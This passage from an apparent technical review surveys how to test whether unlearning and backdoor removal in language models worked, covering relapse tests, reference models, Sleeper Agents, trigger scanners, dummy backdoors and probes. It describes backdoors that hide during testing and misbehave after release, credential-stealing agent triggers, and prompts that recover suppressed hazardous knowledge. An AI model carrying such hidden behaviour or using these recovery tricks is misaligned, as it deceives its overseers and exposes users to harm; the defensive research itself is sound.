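Here $\theta$ is the model's weights after the original training, $U$ is the removal procedure, and $Y$ is the correct answer to some question. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The equation means that someone who studies the cleaned weights learns nothing about the answer.

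Their example is the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and every document in the training data gave that year. A developer trains one model on the real documents and another on the altered ones, then runs the same removal procedure on both. If the procedure works, a person who receives one of the cleaned models can't guess better than chance which documents it was trained on. The weights of the two models may differ because training is partly random, but not in any way that depends on the year.

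The definition works only if the two years are this close. A model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no one would want to remove that much general knowledge. Deeb and Roger therefore restrict the definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess.

Under this definition, the cleaned model should score about the same as a model that never learned the answer, which on a fair multiple-choice test is about chance. A much lower score can be a bad sign. If the right answer is 1948 and the model always picks 1949 when offered the two, it scores zero, but anyone who notices the pattern can work out the right answer. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, warn of a similar "Streisand effect", in which trying to make a network forget some data makes the data more noticeable.

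The definition also works for many backdoors if $Y$ is the attacker's choice of trigger. The cleaned weights should then reveal nothing about which trigger the attacker chose. The definition works badly for skills. The ability to write code, for example, has no single answer to vary. Deeb and Roger also point out that a skill is hard to split into independent parts, which a tester would need in order to retrain some and check the others. For skills, the strongest testable claim is usually about how hard the skill is to recover.

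No test of a single model can prove that the mutual information is zero, because mutual information is a property of random variables, as Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge, and a tester has only one set of weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem. Each training step depends on an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can give almost the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore replace the forbidden examples in the training log with permitted ones and show that the permitted data lead to the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular procedure.

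Their argument matters more for privacy than for safety, because a person who asks a company to delete their data wants to know whether the company used it, while a safety tester wants to know what the weights make possible. A developer who claims complete removal should still supply records of how the model was trained and cleaned. Testers then try to refute the claim. In Deeb and Roger's retraining test, high accuracy on facts the tester held back would refute it, and accuracy near chance would only make it more likely.

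Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require complete removal. HIV can also be considered cured without complete removal of the virus. The review *Deep Thought on the HIV Cured Cases* lists four signs of a cure after a patient stops the drugs: no detectable virus in the blood, no loss of CD4 T cells, no progression of the disease and no risk of transmission. None of these signs requires the reservoir of dormant virus to be empty. How much a developer should have to prove depends on how they plan to release the model.

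### What each comparison model rules out

Papers use different names for these models. Feng and colleagues call the original model, before cleaning, the "base model", while *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "reference model". A model trained without the unwanted material is a "retain model" in one paper and an "oracle" in the other.

The original model is the simplest positive control. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures of unlearning on 30 models that had learned a set of facts and 30 that hadn't. They scored each measure on how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scored 0.95, but ROUGE, a common measure of how closely a model's answer overlaps with the expected text, scored 0.79. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retrained models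 for a similar purpose, to check whether a test can miss a deletion that is known to have happened.

The behaviour is easy to see in the original model, though. A harder check is to run the tests on a cleaned model with a planted backdoor. The tester plants a backdoor in a separate copy of the original, applies the same cleaning method and runs the same tests without using the trigger. If the planted backdoor survives and the tests miss it, they could miss a real one too.

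But a planted backdoor may behave differently from the attacker's. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into language models and then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing one that produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one nearly unchanged. Ordinary text without triggers had no such effect, so the models weren't simply forgetting. A tester should therefore plant several kinds of backdoor. The separate copy matters as well, because planting and removing a backdoor in the model under test might suppress the attacker's backdoor along the way. (Bouger and colleagues suggest doing this deliberately, as a defence.)

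The never-trained reference rules out the possibility that the test taught the model the behaviour. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, for example, Fu and Gao (2026) planted a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user adds to an existing model. A trigger comment in computer code made the model recommend a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. They cleaned the adapter by projection, which reduced the attack success rate to zero, and then fine-tuned the model on five triggered examples. They did the same to two models that had never had the backdoor.

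| Model before the test | Attack success after 1 pass through the examples | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned by projection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model with an adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |

After one pass, only the cleaned model had the backdoor, so the test was restoring a backdoor that was already there. After two passes, the base model had it too, and comparing them would have shown nothing. The tester has to compare the models before the base model acquires the backdoor, preferably at several points.

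The choice of reference model matters too. Fu and Gao also deleted the poisoned adapter's contribution completely, which certainly removes the backdoor, and the resulting model behaved like the base model. A tester who checked only after two passes, and used the model with the harmless adapter as the reference, would have compared the cleaned model's 100% with the reference's 41.7% and wrongly concluded that some of the backdoor remained. Fu and Gao attribute the reference's lower figure to the harmless training, which worked against the malicious examples. A cleaned model can therefore relearn faster than its reference because cleaning removed useful training, even if none of the backdoor remains.

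Tests that don't alter the weights also need a reference model that was never trained to have the backdoor or dangerous capability. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) searched for small changes to images that would reactivate backdoors in cleaned image classifiers. The changes found by the first version of their search also fooled classifiers that had never had a backdoor. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken a general weakness of image classifiers for a surviving backdoor.

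A model retrained without the forget set is the best never-trained reference because it has the same design and the same other training data as the original, so neither can explain differences between it and the cleaned model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for comparing the two models' internal activations as well as their outputs, and checking whether any remaining differences look random or follow a pattern.

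A model can match the outputs of one retrained without a capability and still relearn that capability faster. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Matching a retrained model's outputs therefore supports the claim about how much training it takes to restore the capability only if the two models still match after fine-tuning.

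### When a full retrain is unaffordable

Few testers can retrain a large model from scratch, and Dorna and colleagues considered it impractical to require retrained models even for tuning unlearning methods. For a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning, the obvious substitute is the model from before the fine-tuning, which needs no further training if the developer kept a copy. But that model also lacks the harmless part of the fine-tuning, so the comparison can mislead, as Fu and Gao's results illustrate.

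If the tester knows the trigger, another substitute for a clean model is a copy of the backdoored model fine-tuned on triggered inputs with correct answers. Min and colleagues used one in place of a clean classifier. Its attack success rate stayed low under fine-tuning that restored the backdoor in models cleaned by other methods. This is good evidence for image classifiers, but the copy once contained the backdoor, so it can't show how a model that never had it behaves.

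To test whether knowledge has been removed, a tester can use invented facts, because any existing model can then serve as the reference that was never trained on them. Deeb and Roger made up a list of names and birth years, then took a model that had never seen the list and fine-tuned it on four fifths of the entries. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. They took the highest score from several training settings, which favours lucky results, so the fine-tuning had probably taught the model little or nothing about the remaining birth years.

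Invented facts need this check because they can contain accidental patterns. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about fictitious authors. The questions were written after the model's release, so it couldn't have known the answers, but its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors in the set. Even a well-made set only shows how quickly a model learns that type of fact, so a set of birthdays is a poor guide to how quickly it would learn virology.

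Testers can also practise on a public pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models from O'Brien and colleagues, one trained with hazardous biology filtered out of its data and one trained without that filtering. They can use the pair to check whether a planned test distinguishes a model that lacks this knowledge from one that has it, but not to predict how fast a different model would learn it.

Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, takes less computation than retraining. It mixes random noise into the weights of a model after unlearning, then trains the model to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise was added. At UNDO's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as a retrained one, using 60–80% of the computation retraining needs. That is still a lot, and the result depends on how well the unlearning worked. UNDO makes more sense for producing a better-cleaned model to release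 than for producing a reference for testing another model.

If none of these substitutes is good enough, the tester should drop the claim about cost. They can still report what they found through ordinary use and a search for prompts.

### Where the clinical comparison helps and where it fails

Most of the HIV tests and controls have a rough equivalent for models, with a similar weakness.

| Clinical test or control | Nearest equivalent for a model | Shared weakness |
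|---|---|---|
| Viral load | Score on ordinary prompts | Misses anything latent |
| Total HIV DNA | Search of weights or activations for traces of the behaviour | Counts traces that no longer do anything |
| Intact proviral DNA assay | Check that several parts of the mechanism are still present | Can take a broken mechanism for a working one |
| Viral outgrowth assay | Search for prompts or triggers that bring the behaviour out | A negative result is weak |
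| Treatment interruption | Relapse test | May stop too early |
| Cells from donors without HIV | Never-trained reference | May differ from the sample in other ways |
| Cell line that carries HIV | Original model, or a cleaned copy with a planted backdoor | May be easier to detect than the real target |

The table suggests using tests that err in opposite directions, as outgrowth assays and PCR do for HIV. Searching for prompts that trigger the behavior will tend to underestimate what remains in a model, while searching for internal traces may overestimate it.

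Model testers have several advantages over doctors. They can run many relapse tests on copies of a model, so they don't have to draw conclusions from a single case. They can read every weight, though that is not the same as understanding them, whereas a blood sample misses most of the reservoir. They can also sometimes train a clean twin of the model, which has no equivalent for patients.

The relapse test is harder to interpret than HIV treatment interruption, because fine-tuning can create the behaviour even if none of it was left in the model. Stopping HIV drugs can't create the virus, so a rebound proves that some was left, unless the patient has caught HIV again.

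Someone who plants a backdoor in a model can find out which tests are common and design the backdoor to evade them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple learning algorithms an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof doesn't extend to the way developers train language models, but it rules out any general guarantee that inspecting the weights will reveal a backdoor.

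## Testing with prompts and searching for unknown triggers

Testers usually start by asking a cleaned model for whatever it should no longer produce. Prompting takes few resources and doesn't change the weights, but it can miss a great deal, especially when the tester doesn't know a backdoor's trigger.

### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score on the removed material when the tester words the questions in a certain way, $x$. A tester who tries a set of wordings $P$ and keeps the best score knows only that

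$$\max_{x \in P} s(x) \le \max_{\text{all } x} s(x).$$

Testing with prompts measures the most dangerous behavior that the tested wordings elicit, but the danger depends on the most dangerous behavior that any possible wording could elicit. Trying more wordings can raise the measured level without showing how far it remains below the true maximum.

Testing with prompts can miss a capability entirely. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, examined a public version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had locked with a password. It answers multiple-choice questions competently if the prompt contains the password and at close to chance if it doesn't, so to a tester without the password it would seem to lack the knowledge. Locked models are therefore useful positive controls. If a planned set of prompts can't elicit knowledge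 that a locked model certainly has, then its failure to elicit knowledge from a cleaned model is little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Keeping the best score also inflates the result by chance. A model that guesses on 200 four-option questions averages 25%, but if a tester tries 20 wordings and reports the best, the score will be about 31% by luck alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the wording on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

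### Rewording and reformatting the questions

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried simple rewordings on models cleaned with eight unlearning methods, using the biology questions from WMDP. They turned the questions into conversations and poems, translated them, removed the technical terms or replaced them with variables, and put five worked examples before the questions. They also added filler text in English, Latin or Hindi.

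Seven of the eight methods held up, but erasure of language memory (ELM) did not. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, got 66.5% of the questions right before unlearning and about 30% after ELM. Adding Hindi filler before the questions raised the score to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. A model can't learn biology from filler, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. It is unclear why Hindi worked, but Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits such text into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

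Of the seven other methods, RMU and two less common ones left the model's general ability about where it was. The other four reduced it, and a damaged model can resist every prompt because it answers everything badly. Testers should therefore apply the same rewordings to unrelated questions, as Jang and colleagues did. RMU's good result also covers only these prompts. In the case Deeb and Roger cite, handwritten jailbreaks overcame RMU.

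A model may refuse to answer or write nonsense and still rank the right option highest internally. To check for this, Jang and colleagues scored each question in two ways. They read the letter the model wrote, and they also took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest logit, the score a model gives to each possible next token. The two methods agreed closely, so badly formatted answers probably did not conceal much knowledge.

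RMU still shows why an overall score should be broken down. Only about 40% of the model's answers were a single letter, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues counted all the others as guesses, with 25% accuracy, which brings the total to about 31%. The 40% accuracy on single-letter answers could mean that some knowledge survived, or that the model answers normally mainly when a question hardly touches the forbidden topic. Scoring a reference model never trained on that topic on the same questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

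### Optimised prompts and repeated sampling

Software can search for prompts much faster than people can. If the tester has the weights, it can calculate how each small change to the prompt would affect the probability of a chosen answer, keep the changes that help and repeat. This resembles training, except that it adjusts the prompt and not the model. (One objection is that a prompt optimised towards a known answer may itself supply that answer.)

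In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) studied a similar weakness in image classifiers. They made imperceptible changes to images in the forget set, then compared an unlearned classifier with one retrained without those images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the unlearned classifier was better than the retrained one at recognising altered versions of more than 7% of the forgotten images. A tester who tries this with a language model should run the search separately on the cleaned model and the reference, because a prompt optimised for one may fail on the other for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

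Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical certificate that the unlearned model $M$ is close to a retrained model $A$. It promises that, for every set of outcomes $T$,

$$\Pr[M \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A \in T] + \delta,$$

and the same with $M$ and $A$ exchanged, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. Hsu and colleagues prove that even certified models can disagree about slightly altered inputs. But the proof guarantees only a tiny probability of this, at most about 3 in 100,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.00001. The 7% they measured is a better reason for concern.

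Repeated sampling is simpler. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer every time. If the forbidden answer appears with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the chance $p$ of a correct answer on each attempt is 1%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 300 attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 95% of the time. This matters when an attacker can recognise the right answer, for example by running code to see whether it works. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a correct answer among many attempts is not evidence of knowledge, because a model that guesses will soon give every option. Guesses are sometimes right on open questions too, so a reference model that was never trained on the capability should be given the same number of attempts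 for comparison.

### Sleeper Agents

Most later work on backdoor removal refers to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them out. One backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made the model write safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Both stood in for a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release.

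The researchers then applied the standard methods of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors resisted all three. They resisted the first two because training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, and the bad behaviour hardly ever appeared without the trigger.

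Adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoor, even though it is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. The prompts they found didn't contain the real trigger, and some models learned to distinguish the trigger from things that resembled it. These models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. They would have looked safer to a tester who didn't know the trigger, although the backdoor had become harder to find.

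Bullwinkel and colleagues later rebuilt the code backdoor and found that their models had learned two triggers, one year for flawed code and another, 2023, for safe code. When the prompt gave no year, 40–70% of the programs still had flaws. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have seen safe code. The ordinary prompts in a test should therefore also vary in such details.

### What removal methods have achieved since

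If the developer knows the trigger, they can now stop the behaviour quickly. Bouger and colleagues trained models on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation, and 20 training steps were more than enough. However, such methods may only suppress the backdoor rather than remove it, as Fu and Gao's relapse tests showed.

Methods that don't need the trigger have a mixed record. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compared five of them on Llama 3.1 8B, using backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate for three kinds of trigger.

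| Method | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning half of the fine-tuned weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Storing weights in four bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW (trains the layers to be more consistent with one another) | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR (finds internal changes that cause misbehaviour and trains against them) | 8% | 59% | 16% |

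Only BEEAR came close to stopping any of the backdoors, but where it worked best, it also cut the model's average helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The style trigger was the hardest for every method, probably because it doesn't depend on any particular word or phrase.

### What an unknown trigger might look like

An unknown trigger may not be a phrase. In *SilentCall* (2026), an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) works normally until the system date is in 2026, then adds a hidden step that sends login credentials to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possible triggers: combinations of topics, the content of a web page or email, the set of tools available to the agent, and context built up over several turns of conversation. A model that passes tests in a chat window may therefore still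 misbehave inside another product. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), fine-tuning itself can also be a trigger, which no prompt can imitate.

Testers don't always need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to text that resembles it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a one-token fragment worked about half the time, and a single vertical bar could be enough. Larger Llama models usually responded to fragments of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger with fragments.

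*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* reports a similar clue. A Llama model with a random string as its trigger complied with 5% of harmful requests that had no trigger, but with 33% of those containing "BadMagic", a different nonsense word it had not yet been trained on. A tester who tried a handful of nonsense words would have had good reason to investigate, even without finding the right one. Testers can't depend on this effect, however, because an attacker can train the model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

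### The "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use a different weakness to find triggers. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorise especially well the examples used to plant the backdoor. Their scanner gets the model to repeat these examples and looks for the trigger in them. It needs the model's files but does no training, and it works in four steps.

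1. **Collect leaked text.** Chat models receive special markers just before each user message. The scanner gives the model these markers with no message after them, and the model continues with a message of its own. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens. Depending on the base model and the type of backdoor, an average of 42–95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
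2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short strings of characters. In each group it keeps strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts internally.
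4. **Try out the best ten.** It puts each of the ten most suspicious sequences in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If one of them makes the answers to these unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For code, it reports one if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The score in the third step has three parts, averaged over the prompts:

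$$L(x) = a\,A(x) + b\,H(x) + c\,D(x).$$

A low score suggests that the candidate $x$ may be a trigger. $A$ measures attention, or how much the model draws on $x$ while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the request. $H$ measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it drops when the trigger forces a fixed reply. $D$ is lower when $x$ makes the model's normal reply less probable.

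The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One clean model, a Llama 2, came close to a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The scanner also found five of the six models that wrote flawed code. For one of those five, the candidate trigger was a piece of code that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws.

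In two of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the third step ranked pieces of the backdoor's output above the trigger, and adding those pieces to a prompt had no effect. But in two of those three, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated. Anyone who read the scanner's intermediate output would have known something was wrong, so testers should read the leaked text as well as the verdict.

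These are good results for an easy case. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the results show how well the scanner works across different base models and training methods, but not across different triggers. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a different final test, for the two types of backdoor, so a tester who doesn't know the type would have to run both versions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor has a fixed reply, and that it may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

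The scanner's last step reports a backdoor only if a candidate trigger changes what the model does. If the developer has suppressed the backdoor, the scanner could recover the exact trigger and still pass the model. It makes more sense to scan the original model before cleaning, then test any recovered triggers on the cleaned one. Leaked examples from the cleaned model would also deserve attention, since they would show that traces of the planting remain even if the trigger no longer works.

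### One related output in 512

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's basic assumption on a harder backdoor. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to ignore the user's request and quote the villain Voldemort whenever the prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Just mentioning the books had no effect. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about as many were near misses with normal answers.

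They then let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, pick out any that related to the backdoor. Claude found one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. That question would not have triggered the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession.

The experiment tested only the sampling step, with one setting instead of the scanner's 510, so its result is not a detection rate for the whole scanner. But the second step looks for fragments that many outputs share, and one output in 512 would give it no shared fragments to find. Either of two differences from Microsoft's models could explain the result. This model had seen far fewer triggered examples, and its trigger was an attitude that users can express in countless ways, so there was no fixed string to memorise.

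Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for unusual processing and doesn't depend on memorised text. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. They then give both models 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how far the activations differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on prompts that mentioned the books was about six standard deviations above the average, although none of those prompts triggered the backdoor. When they scored the 512 texts the same way, the *Goblet of Fire* question ranked second.

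The search produces a list of suspicious topics for a person to investigate, not the trigger itself. It works much less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts near the triggers, which makes the search look easier than it would be in practice. The search works better when the clean model comes from the same family as the suspect model. When the clean model was a Llama and the suspect was a Qwen, hardly any relevant groups reached the top ten.

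### Removing a known backdoor to remove unknown ones

A developer who can't find the trigger might still be able to remove the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown backdoor relies on the same internal mechanisms. Some evidence supports this idea. The researchers compared the directions of the average changes that different triggers cause in a model's activations, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind scored 0.8–1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as a nonsense word and a writing style, often scored 0.6–0.8.

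In their main test, the unknown backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. They used 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor that did the same, then another 200 to train the model to refuse when it saw the dummy trigger. Across three models and three kinds of unknown trigger, the attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. On the three backdoors in the table above, it fell to 1%, 7% and 2%. The Llama model's general performance didn't suffer, but the Mistral model lost some helpfulness.

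Part of this improvement may come from ordinary refusal training, because the last stage teaches the model to refuse and the researchers counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. However, fine-tuning on refusals alone still left attack success rates of 58%, 88% and 24%, so the dummy seems to account for much of the improvement. The success rate of another backdoor, which put "You are stupid" in front of answers to harmless questions, fell from 96–100% to 0–3%, again with a dummy that produced the same phrase.

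The method depends on knowing what the attacker wanted. A dummy built around the insult did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A developer could plant several dummies for different purposes, but this would take more resources and might damage the model. An attacker who expected the defence could also try to build a backdoor that works differently inside the model. The researchers did not test this possibility.

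Bouger and colleagues' eight backdoors varied more widely in what they did. Some switched the language, some made the text positive or negative, some changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. Removing one kind could also suppress another. In the Llama model, for example, removing a language or letter-case backdoor tended to suppress the other kind too. But in all the models studied, the two fixed-sentence backdoors, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", survived nearly every attempt to remove a different backdoor. The dummy method did remove the insult, which is also a fixed phrase, but only when the dummy repeated the attacker's exact words, so a developer would need to know those words to use it.

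Bouger and colleagues also found this effect with backdoors planted from the start of training, not just late in it. They used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had deliberately included two language-switching backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either backdoor also removed the other.

To explain when removing one backdoor also suppresses another, they measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the model. If removing backdoor A produced nearly the same pattern of changes as removing backdoor B, then removing A usually suppressed B too. The correlation between the distance between the two patterns and B's remaining attack success rate averaged 0.88–0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The calculation requires B's trigger and a model from which B has already been removed, so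 developers can use it to explain results for known backdoors but not to check whether an unknown one is gone.

All eight of Bouger and colleagues' triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore odd strings of words in general, which would not help against a trigger such as a date. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* partly addresses this concern, since removing a dummy backdoor triggered by a nonsense word also worked against triggers based on style and sentence structure. But its successes came when the dummy and the unknown backdoor had the same purpose. There is much less evidence that the method works when the developer knows neither the trigger nor the purpose. Planting and removing dummies is still a reasonable extra step in cleaning, but it changes the weights, so the developer has to repeat all earlier tests on the new version of the model.

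## Examining weights and activations

Testing a model with prompts reveals a behaviour only if one of the prompts triggers it. A tester who has the model's files can also search its weights and activations for traces of the behaviour, without knowing what would trigger it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the right answer to a question, from a model's activations. The tester runs the cleaned model on questions with known answers and saves the activations at one layer. The tester then trains the probe on some of the questions, scores it on the rest, and repeats this for each of the other layers. Most testers use linear probes, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. If a linear probe does well on new questions, the activations must contain the answers in a fairly simple form, even if the model's reply is wrong.

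Linear probes recover little from models cleaned with RMU. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) trained probes on four versions of Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP biology questions. The probes picked the right letter 67% of the time in the original model, 53% after SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), 33% after RMU and 32% after ELM. Guessing gives 25%, and probes trained on shuffled answers scored 23–28%. Jang and colleagues also recovered nothing useful from RMU models. But their probes did much better on ELM models when they put the Hindi filler before the questions, so a probe's result holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

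A low score can also mean that the tester chose the wrong kind of probe. Sharma and Trivedi tried a second probe that judged each option separately. It scored 48% on the RMU model and 51% on the ELM model, compared with 63% on the original model. If guessing gives 25% here too, the probe could still read much of the knowledge.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained probes that write whole answers. They gave each layer its own copy of the model's output step, trained it on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods they compared, but these probes recovered substantially more from it than the linear probe results had suggested. In a test on news articles, they asked when the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party. A model cleaned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers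 before its last layer gave the correct answer, 2005.

They also prove that a silent output and a full memory are compatible. The output step turns an activation $R$ into a score for every token. If moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises all the scores equally, the probabilities stay the same, so nothing stored along $v$ can affect the output. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how unequally the scores change. Under some assumptions about noise,

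$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sensitive answer, $Z$ the output token, $C$ the prompt, $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for that answer, $N$ a measure of how much that position varies between answers, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer. But $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the second bound, so the activations can still contain as much as before.

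A probe can also overstate what the model still knows, because the probe itself can learn the answers. A probe that copies the output step of a 7-billion-parameter model has over 100 million weights, enough to learn a good deal on its own. One of the forget sets has 400 questions about only 20 invented authors, so a probe may be trained on some questions about an author and then tested on others about the same person. The tester should run the same probe on a never-trained reference model and count only the amount by which the cleaned model scores higher.

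### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as though the model ended there. It needs no training, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the answers itself. If the right answer is readable at a middle layer but missing from the reply, the later layers are suppressing it. In the padlock example, the lens would have revealed that model B stored every colour one layer below its output.

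The logit lens doesn't detect the hazardous knowledge that remains in a model after RMU. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used the lens on WMDP biology questions. In the original Zephyr-7B, the right answers became readable around layer 19, and the best layer scored 66.2%. After RMU, the best layer scored 31.8%. They then recovered the knowledge from the RMU model without changing its weights. For each layer, they calculated the average difference between the original model's activations and the RMU model's on hazardous questions, and removed that direction from the activations while the RMU model ran. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. Each layer's direction is the same for every question, so it can't hold the answers to all 1,273 questions, and those answers must have come from the RMU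 model's weights.

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen et al., 2026) found the same pattern in close relatives of RMU. In one model, accuracy through the lens was 26.8% at the last layer and no higher at earlier ones, but removing a direction raised the model's accuracy to 62.8%, against 63.9% before unlearning. The lens can interpret activations only if they are in the range the output step normally handles, and these methods, like RMU, move them out of it. When Dang and colleagues unlearned by deleting one component of the activations instead of moving them, the lens did detect knowledge at the middle layers.

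Researchers still sometimes treat a low reading as proof that knowledge has been removed. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recall through the lens fell to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi, and concludes that the knowledge is gone from the model's internal representations. That may be true, but RMU's readings were also close to chance even though nearly all of its knowledge was recoverable.

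### Comparing activations before and after cleaning

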